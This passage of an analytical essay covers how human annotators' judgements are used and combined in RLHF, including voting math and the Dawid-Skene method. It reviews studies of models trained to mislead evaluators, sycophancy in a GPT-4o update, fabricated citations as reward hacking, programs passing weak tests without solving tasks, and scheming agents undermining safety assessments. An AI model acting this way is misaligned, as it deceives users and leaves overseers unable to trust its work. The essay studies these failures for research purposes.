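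Anthropic took a looser approach that year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers didn't screen workers for agreement, and when they measured it later, they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time. They preferred workers whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, and hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They also tried having workers review one another's choices. Workers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so grading workers on agreement would have penalised some of the people whose conversations were most useful.

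Coyne classifies this as evidence, but it is hard to say what it was evidence of. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Their judgements therefore weren't reliable evidence even of facts that anyone could have checked. The workers weren't much of a sample of the public either, since at an early stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues say they were testing a training method and had avoided the question of how deployed models should behave. It may be more accurate to say that they left the annotators' job undefined. They suggested that an independent organisation, answerable to a wider range of people, might create such data in future, which would be closer to treating annotators' judgement as authority.

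Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups make up the jury that decides a label, and in what proportions. But it meets Coyne's own condition for authority only when the developer picks a representative jury.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still compared answers for helpfulness, but an AI model judged harmlessness using written principles. Coyne sees choosing the principles as extension, because the designers do it. He thinks the model draws on the moral views and community standards in its training text when it applies a principle, which makes that step more like evidence or authority.

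### Which jobs can go together

Coyne thinks authority and extension can't be combined. A panel's authority depends on its independence, which it loses when the designers screen its members for agreement, coach them with examples and overrule them.

Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and an outside standard when the two differ. They don't conflict when the designers want the model to meet the outside standard. For example, if the designers want drug doses to be correct, they should hire pharmacists, whether or not the pharmacists think like them.

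Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne uses an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have two reasons to accept a jury's verdict: juries tend to get the facts right, and their members are drawn at random from the public. Coyne admits that it is hard to say in advance how a developer should combine the two.

He names three ways in which a project can go wrong by confusing the jobs.

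**Self-defeat** occurs when parts of a project work against each other, for example when a developer sets out to learn a community's views and then removes annotators who disagree with the designers. Coyne finds minor cases in both 2022 projects. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgement with the workers'. OpenAI's researchers asked applicants which groups' sensitive topics they could recognise, a question Coyne thinks suits evidence better than extension. This second criticism seems too harsh, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and the question therefore seems to fall under Coyne's own exception.

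**Fragmentation** occurs when instructions don't specify whose standard annotators should apply, so the data mix judgements that do different jobs. Coyne's example is an InstructGPT instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, which also define each word, give examples and explain how to trade one quality against another. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

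The instructions still mix standards. They define harmlessness but have annotators decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. One annotator could read this as a request for personal taste and another as a hint about the company's policy, and both could honestly report that the task was clear.

**Misattribution** occurs when a company's public account of its annotators doesn't match how it used them. If a company says the public decided how its model behaves, but chose annotators for agreeing with its staff, some of the blame for a harmful answer appears to shift to people who never had control. Outsiders can't easily catch this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public alignment reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to assess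 whether deployed systems reflect a range of views.

### Whether the standard settles the job

Coyne thinks the right job depends mainly on what kind of standard lies behind the question. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Behind any question to an annotator is a standard that holds whatever anyone believes, a standard that a community's views create, or no standard that settles it.
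2. If the standard holds whatever anyone believes, a judgement is useful only if it tracks that standard, so the annotator supplies evidence about a fact.
3. If a community's views create the standard, the annotator supplies evidence about those views.
4. If no standard settles the question, there is nothing to supply evidence about, so the annotator's job is extension or authority.

On this argument, answering a question about a drug dose requires evidence about a fact, while deciding whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song requires evidence about a community. Coyne recommends using both kinds of evidence. One answer can raise several kinds of question, so he would build a separate pipeline for each quality being judged.

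The second premise also covers judgements that can't be checked. If moral realism is true, annotators could supply evidence about moral facts, but no developer could write a gold label that everyone had to accept. When a question has a quick public test, the developer may not need the annotator's evidence at all, just as someone who wants to know when the last train leaves can look at the timetable instead of asking five people.

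The fourth premise leaves two jobs open, extension and authority, and Coyne accepts that the standard doesn't always determine which applies. He adds that a company owns its model and has a reputation to protect, which favours extension, as does the fact that extension makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. But extension also leaves decisions that affect many people to a few designers, and the more such a decision needs democratic legitimacy, the stronger the case for authority.

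Coyne assigns the 2020 US presidential election to authority. He asks whether a model should say who won or refuse to answer, and the certified results don't settle that. A representative panel could reasonably decide that a model should stay out of election disputes. The case looks like a counterexample to the argument because anyone can check the certified results and see that Joe Biden won, so the second premise seems to call for evidence about a fact. But the panel couldn't change who won, and if it allowed an answer, the developer should still check the name against the results.

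This rescues the argument but leaves a problem. For every factual question, including the one about drug doses, someone must also decide whether the model should answer it. Coyne gives the public a say in that decision when the question is politically controversial. But a fact can become controversial just because enough people dispute it, so a determined group could get a well-documented fact put to a vote by denying it loudly enough.

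Coyne says there is no correct answer to whether a model should sound excited or neutral, and he leaves the choice largely to the designers because the model is theirs. Annotators may help if they know what customers like. Elsewhere he lists whether a tone is "culturally appropriate" among the questions that a community's views settle. Both claims can be right because they concern different questions. A company can choose to make its model chatty, and a poll can still show that most readers in a particular country find that rude.

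Coyne leaves the choice of tone to the designers and the choice to answer the election question to the public, though neither has a public test. Ownership can't explain the difference, because the company owns the model in both cases. He is judging that the public has a much larger stake in how models handle elections than in how cheerful they sound. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about who is entitled to decide, and it doesn't follow from whether the choices can be checked. Some choices also belong to both categories. Whether a model writes "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants" is both a matter of style and a political controversy, so someone has to decide which it mainly is before anyone knows whom to ask.

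## Votes on questions that can be checked

When a question has a right answer, each annotator's vote is a measurement of that answer, and combining several votes can be more accurate than using one. Whether combining them helps depends on how often each annotator is right and whether annotators tend to get the same questions wrong.

### When a majority beats its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches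 1.

With five annotators, the majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

$$P_5 = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For $p = 0.7$ the three terms are about 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. For $p = 0.4$ they add up to 32%. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the annotators have, so a group whose members are usually wrong does worse than any one of them.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
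|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

The theorem applies only if one option is already correct before anyone votes. If five people vote for whichever of two condolence letters they like better, $p$ has no meaning, and a larger majority is no more accurate than a smaller one.

### Giving better annotators more weight

A simple majority counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some annotators are better than others. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the best alternative, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. If both options are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, the rule most likely to find the right answer gives annotator $i$ the weight

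$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the option with the larger total. The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms does the same job as multiplying. An annotator at 50% gets a weight of 0, because a coin toss is no evidence. One at 40% gets a negative weight, so a vote for A counts slightly in favour of B.

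Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and five who are right 60% of the time all choose B. The first has a weight of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Each of the others has a weight of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, or about 2.03 for all five, so A wins narrowly. The odds in favour of A are 9 to $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, so A is right about 54% of the time in such cases.

A sixth annotator who is right 60% of the time would reverse the result when the group is unanimous. But a simple majority of all seven would be right only 79% of the time, so a developer who counted votes equally would do better to ask only the best annotator.

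In practice the developer has to estimate the $p_i$, usually from questions with known answers. Someone who gets 9 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%. This is a problem with small samples, because someone who gets 10 out of 10 right has an infinite estimated weight and would outvote any number of colleagues. For small samples Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but using it means giving up some of the benefit of one very good annotator. In the example above, the annotator at 90% would get a weight of 0.4 and the five at 60% would get 0.5 between them, so B would win.

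### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often a developer has many votes and no known answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may not be available. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together. Ipeirotis (2011) sets it out as a loop:

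1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving better annotators more weight.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the results settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 60%, but the developer doesn't know this. If they err independently, we'd expect all three to agree on 44 questions. Ana would disagree with both of the others on 12, Ben on 14 and Chloe on 30.

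The first guess for each question is the majority answer. Ana matches it on 88 questions, Ben on 86 and Chloe on 70. These counts overstate Ben's and Chloe's accuracy, partly because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The counts give weights of 1.99 for Ana, 1.82 for Ben and 0.85 for Chloe. On the 12 questions where Ana disagrees with the other two, their combined weight still exceeds hers, but their answer has a 66% probability of being correct. The next round therefore counts their answer as 66% of an answer and Ana's as 34%, which lowers the estimates for Ben and Chloe.

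| Estimated accuracy | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| One round later | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| Where the estimates settle | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm takes many rounds to reach the last row, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". By then Ana's weight is 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.79, so the 12 disputed questions switch to her answer. Without using any known answers, the algorithm gets about 90% of the final answers right, a small gain over 88% for the majority vote.

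It seems odd that votes alone could reveal who is accurate. The information is in how often pairs of annotators agree. If two independent annotators have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and agree on a share $g$ of the questions, then

$$2g - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%, so the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2 = 0.64$, so Ana's accuracy is 90%.

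That accuracy could also be 10%, because 0.64 has two square roots. The same votes would appear if every correct answer were reversed and all three annotators were usually wrong, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%. *BayesPath* (2026), which adapts the method to an AI system that reads microscope slides, notes that, in general, votes determine the error rates only up to a relabelling of the answers. Starting from the majority vote relies on the unstated assumption that the annotators are mostly right.

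The full method doesn't give each annotator a single accuracy. It estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer for each true answer. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the third step then computes

$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{k,\,z_m},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of questions whose answer is $k$, $z_m$ is annotator $m$'s vote, and $\theta^{(m)}_{k,z_m}$ is the probability that this annotator votes $z_m$ when the truth is $k$.

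An example from Ipeirotis shows why the whole table is useful. One worker marked nearly every website "G", including 99.9% of the sites that really were G and 99.2% of those that were X. If 95% of all sites were G, this worker would be right about 95% of the time, but each "G" vote would hardly change the odds that a site was G. One of the worker's very rare "X" votes would favour X by about 16 to 1.

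The method maximises a non-convex function, so the loop can settle on a local maximum instead of the highest one. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) notes this problem and proposes a better starting guess than the majority vote. The more serious weakness is that the method assumes annotators' errors are independent given the true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains.

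### What gold labels add

With a few questions that have known answers, the developer can tell whether Ana is right 90% or 10% of the time, and can measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, study how many such questions are enough when people estimate quantities such as prices. But each one uses up an answer that the annotator could have given to a question whose answer is unknown.

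*VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, combines gold labels with the Dawid-Skene method in two ways. It keeps the gold labels fixed while the method iteratively estimates the rest, and it sets each crowd annotator's starting error rates from their mistakes on the gold questions. But each gold label is based on five independent annotations, which protect against one careless person but much less against a mistake that most people would make.

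### Errors that annotators share

Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that link voters' errors even when ballots are secret, including shared evidence, shared assumptions, and conditions such as noise or heat. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to paid annotators in managed workplaces. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could push their comparisons in a consistent direction.

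The answers themselves are also a common cause, since every annotator reads the same text. Suppose that on three quarters of the questions each annotator is right 80% of the time. On the remaining quarter, the wrong answer is better written, and each annotator is right only 40% of the time. Average accuracy is 70%, as in the first example, but a majority of five is now right 79% of the time instead of 84%. Majority accuracy is 80% with 11 annotators and falls to about 75.5% with 101. It approaches 75% as the group grows, because a very large group gets all the misleading questions wrong and the rest right.

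The Dawid-Skene method can make this worse. For example, four annotators might always choose the better-written answer while a fifth looks up the facts. If the better-written answer is wrong a quarter of the time, the four outvote the fifth whenever they disagree. The method then estimates that the four are always right and the fifth is right 75% of the time, when in fact the fifth is always right and the four are right 75% of the time. Gold questions would correct these estimates, but only if enough of them included a well-written wrong answer.

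In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much different errors affect people's ratings of a text's overall quality. They collected 4,440 annotations of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training on these ratings would reward a model only slightly for getting its facts right.

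Hosking and colleagues then changed the tone. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't, and collected another 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the model's normal tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.)

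Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers. That correlation doesn't establish which caused which, since good answers may sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. It suggests that more crowdworkers would have given a more precise estimate of how accurate the answers sounded.

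### Answers trained to convince

If annotators share a weakness, training a model on their judgements may teach it to exploit that weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. They trained one version with a reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and another with a reward model built for the task. In a programming task, the model wrote Python programs.

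They then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
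|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the second row, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, below Condorcet's threshold of 50%. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, the accuracy of a majority vote of five would have fallen from 63% to 34%. The evaluators were not putting in less effort, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

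*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) raises a strong objection to the reading results. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. Neither the language model nor the reward model had much chance of learning which answers were correct, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. Wen told them that the story was deliberately withheld from the reward model to match the position of human judges in an earlier study. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that Wen's paper didn't mention the choice.

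They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both the language model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found that about 35% of the prompts in the programming task had also lost text, but they didn't rerun that task, the task-specific version or the human study.

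Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and nothing in the rerun changes that. But I would drop the conclusion that ordinary RLHF produces such models, because the reading experiment is poor evidence for it. The rerun suggests that a model may learn to be correct instead if it can find the right answer and its reward is computed with access to the evidence for that answer.

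Later work supports the claims about human reviewers more than the claims about training. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system in a task with objective answers. When they had to supply a correction for each label they marked as wrong, they corrected less and left more errors in place. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected less than sceptics, who changed more labels that were already right. Over half of the annotators skipped the survey on attitudes, so this result is less certain. Paying the best performers a bonus made no meaningful difference.

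Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A made-up reference is a good test case because it looks as scholarly as a real one until someone searches for it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available versions of models, taken before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after that training. Asking for citations made fabrication much worse in the versions taken after training, but not in those taken before.

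A simple preference model that looked only at surface features of the citations, not at whether they existed, preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because of the number of citations. No people rated the answers. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that only follows the instruction to cite sources might behave the same way. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

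### The update OpenAI withdrew

Annotators can also share a preference for answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

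OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

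The review before launch relied on some of the same evidence. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few experts' unease against the users' approval. It launched the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

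More users wouldn't have helped. A thumbs-up may be a good measure of whether someone liked an answer, but it is a bad measure of accuracy when people like hearing that they are right. Much of what was wrong with the update, such as the flattery, has no public test, but some sycophancy does. A developer can ask a model the same factual question twice, once from a user who believes the right answer and once from a user who believes a wrong one, and see whether the model's answer changes.

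Chandna and colleagues cite user feedback as a case where production systems learned to mislead people, and they distinguish it from feedback by paid annotators. The distinction matters because a developer can give annotators time, sources and instructions to check answers, while a user chatting about a grievance has no such instructions and has a stake in the answer.

### When the check should win

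When annotators vote on something that can be checked, the developer should let the check overrule the vote. Suppose four of five annotators prefer a note that has a warmer tone but gives the wrong train time. The developer should use the timetable to decide which time is right, and can still count the votes towards tone. Treating the timetable as a sixth voter would be a mistake, because the four annotators would then outvote it on a matter of fact.

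In practice this means running cheap checks before annotators see the answers, so that nobody spends effort voting on a sum. If a check is too expensive to run on everything, the developer can run it on a random sample and use the results as gold labels, making sure to include answers that are confident, fluent and wrong. (Some answer keys won't exist until long after training, and those questions need other methods.)

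Checks can be wrong too, sometimes often. In 2026, OpenAI audited programming benchmarks and found tests that rejected correct programs and tests that accepted incomplete ones. Naboulsi reviews two more audits from that year. In one, Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks across five benchmarks and found that a model could pass 16% of them without doing the task. In the other, Wang and colleagues found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents and built exploits that passed tasks without solving them.

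Another problem with answer keys is that many began as votes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people without a time limit had decided which answers were correct. A key made this way can contain the errors it should catch, and an annotator who shares those errors will score better against it than one who doesn't.

A program that only compares final answers with an answer key, even a correct one, rewards right answers reached by invalid reasoning. In another 2026 study that Naboulsi describes, Ren and colleagues looked for correct answers that models had reached by invalid shortcuts, such as trying possibilities until one fitted. They found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy science and mathematics problems and in 37.4% of solutions to the hardest. Their detector missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher.

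Training also makes errors in a check worse, because a model rewarded for exploiting a flaw will learn to repeat it. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows this, although it was designed to imitate human judges. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average, but a program earned a reward of 1 by passing the two simplest, because the human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After training, incorrect programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program did so while passing only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often.

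The damage may spread beyond the flawed tasks. Naboulsi reports that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments chosen because they were open to reward hacking, and that the model then misbehaved well outside them. Many of their standard alignment tests showed no change.

The weights from earlier in this section give a rough estimate of how accurate a check must be before it should override a vote. If five independent annotators are each right 70% of the time and all agree, their votes give odds of $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1, in favor of their answer. A check would have to be right more than 98.6% of the time to outweigh them, and many checks are less accurate than that. A three-to-two vote is much weaker, and any check that is right more than 70% of the time would outweigh it.

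But the odds of 69 to 1 assume that annotators make errors independently. If they instead do badly on a quarter of the questions, as in the example with the better-written wrong answers, five matching votes give odds of only about 12.6 to 1. A check that is right 93% of the time would beat them. If the wrong answers sounded even better, a less accurate check would be enough.

When all five annotators disagree with a check, it is sensible to inspect the check before training on either verdict, by reading the test or looking up the source behind the answer key. If the check is wrong, repairing it corrects the grades it gives to all later answers. Zhong and colleagues made this kind of repair when they hardened the tests they had found to be exploitable. If the annotators are wrong, there is no similar repair, because the next five people will probably find the same answer just as convincing.

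## Questions with an answer that cannot be checked in time

An annotator has to pick the better of two forecasts of next spring's inflation rate. Once the official figure comes out, anyone can see which forecast was closer, but a developer who wants to train on the comparison this month has only the annotator's opinion. Wei lists speed among the properties that make a task verifiable, but a test can also be unavailable for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

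### Waiting, paying and asking an expert

| Judgement | What would settle it | What is in the way | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inflation forecast is closer? | The published figure | Time | Waiting |
| Which research idea is worth more? | Carrying out both | Cost | Money |
| Is the mole in this photograph malignant? | A biopsy | The annotator's lack of training | A dermatologist |
| Which strategy memo is better? | Following both | A company can follow only one | Sometimes nothing |
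| Does this long argument show that an AI system is safe? | Releasing the system | The test could cause the harm | Expertise, in part |

Spending more money will not make the inflation figure available sooner. A developer can avoid the delay by asking the model about past events that are too recent to be in its training text. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing the same with finished research projects whose results are known but are not in the model's training text.

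When an annotator can't judge an answer, an expert may be able to. Sometimes the expert can also write a list of requirements that makes the answer easier for everyone to judge. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post, describes a trial in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so pass-or-fail grading would have shown no progress until then. Judged against a list of 14 requirements, the attempts improved from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so bad that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task itself would have looked unverifiable. But this experiment already had a known correct version, and it is much harder to list the requirements for a good new idea.

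Strategy memos are even harder to check. If a company follows one of two memos and its sales rise, nobody learns how the other would have worked. A chain of shops could try each memo in different towns, but a government negotiating a treaty gets one attempt. The goal may also be unclear, which *Benchmarking Real Work* treats as a separate reason a task is hard to evaluate. If one annotator judges a memo by next year's profit and another by whether the company will survive for 20 years, someone has to choose the goal before later results can show which memo was better.

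### Paying to test 43 research ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. It gave each researcher one idea, chosen at random within the topics that researcher preferred. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each project took 103 hours on average and ended in a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. At the study's rates of pay, testing an idea cost about $2,850, not counting computing. An earlier study had collected experts' scores for the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

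| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, before anyone tried the idea | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, afterwards | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, afterwards | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead, and their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. It is less certain that they ended up worse, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so its results are better evidence about reviewers than about what AI can do now. An idea's scores on paper mostly correlated only weakly with its scores after someone had tried it.

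This test still relied on opinion, because an experiment can show whether a method beats competing methods, but reviewers had to judge how exciting that result was. A three-month project also cannot show whether an idea will matter in ten years.

### Why approval doesn't show correctness

Bowkis and colleagues consider a case where money, waiting and expertise may all fail. Under one leading proposal, AI agents would gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help produce a safety assessment of the next, estimating the probability that the new agents aren't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

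1. The plan needs an assessment that is accurate about the risk as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can measure alignment directly, because releasing a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm isn't an acceptable test. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, then judge how much these show and combine many uncertain results.
3. Human judgement of this work is systematically flawed, so people will approve some mistakes.
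4. Agents trained on people's approval learn to produce work that people approve, whether or not it is correct.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, a mistake may come to light only after the release of a dangerous system.
6. Developers therefore need agents that do this work reliably the first time, and training directly on approval can't provide them.

Training on approval can concentrate errors where reviewers miss them, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of every 100 draft arguments, 80 are sound, 10 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. Reviewers approve only 70% of the sound arguments, because those are hard to follow. They approve 10% of the obviously flawed ones and 90% of the subtly flawed ones, which read smoothly. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share of the drafts by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total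 100%.

| Rounds of training | Share of drafts with a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 61% |

The first round helps because it removes most of the obvious flaws. After that, almost all remaining flaws are subtle, and training makes them more common. If reviewers approved 95% of the sound arguments instead, the share of arguments with a flaw would keep falling. The danger is greatest when reviewers approve persuasive but flawed arguments more often than sound ones.

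Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may miss agents' errors. Some of these errors won't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

Agents that share weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes, as annotators with a shared bias do. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new agent is safe rather than scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the final odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the agent is scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they show nothing if it is false. The chance of scheming is then about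 5%, even if no paper contains an error.

The argument is a strong warning against treating approval as proof, but a weaker guide to how often approval misleads, because Bowkis and colleagues support the claim of flawed judgement mainly with episodes from the history of science, such as physicists' long belief in the aether. They also say that many errors made by today's agents are relatively easy to catch. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is more hopeful about experimental alignment work because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would credit much of that record to repeated testing, which a safety assessment can't safely rely on.

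One proposed remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, though this is hard to confirm without some way to judge the original task. Another is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. That may help, but experts will still disagree on some of the smaller judgements, and someone has to combine them without treating correlated errors as independent.

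### Making expert feedback go further

The problem is easier to manage when experts can judge the work well but don't have time to judge much of it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well a small amount of expert feedback can train a model, using stronger language models in place of human experts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment project, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged those. In both cases, the judging model critiqued each answer and scored it from 0 to 100.

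Ye and Benton trained the model against scores from a cheaper grader based on the same model. They then collected new critiques from the expert, used them to improve the grader, and continued training. In one version, they put a few of the expert's gradings, or a rubric based on them, into the grader's prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the grader's parameters to imitate the expert's judgements.

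They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}.$$

The $S$ terms are average scores from the expert after the method, before training, and after training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training needed on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans.

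| Cheap grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The grader did about as well on the plans without feedback in its prompt as with it. Fine-tuning worked much better, but in the story task it needed the written critiques. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, the expert began to think less of the stories within 200 training steps of each update. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores.

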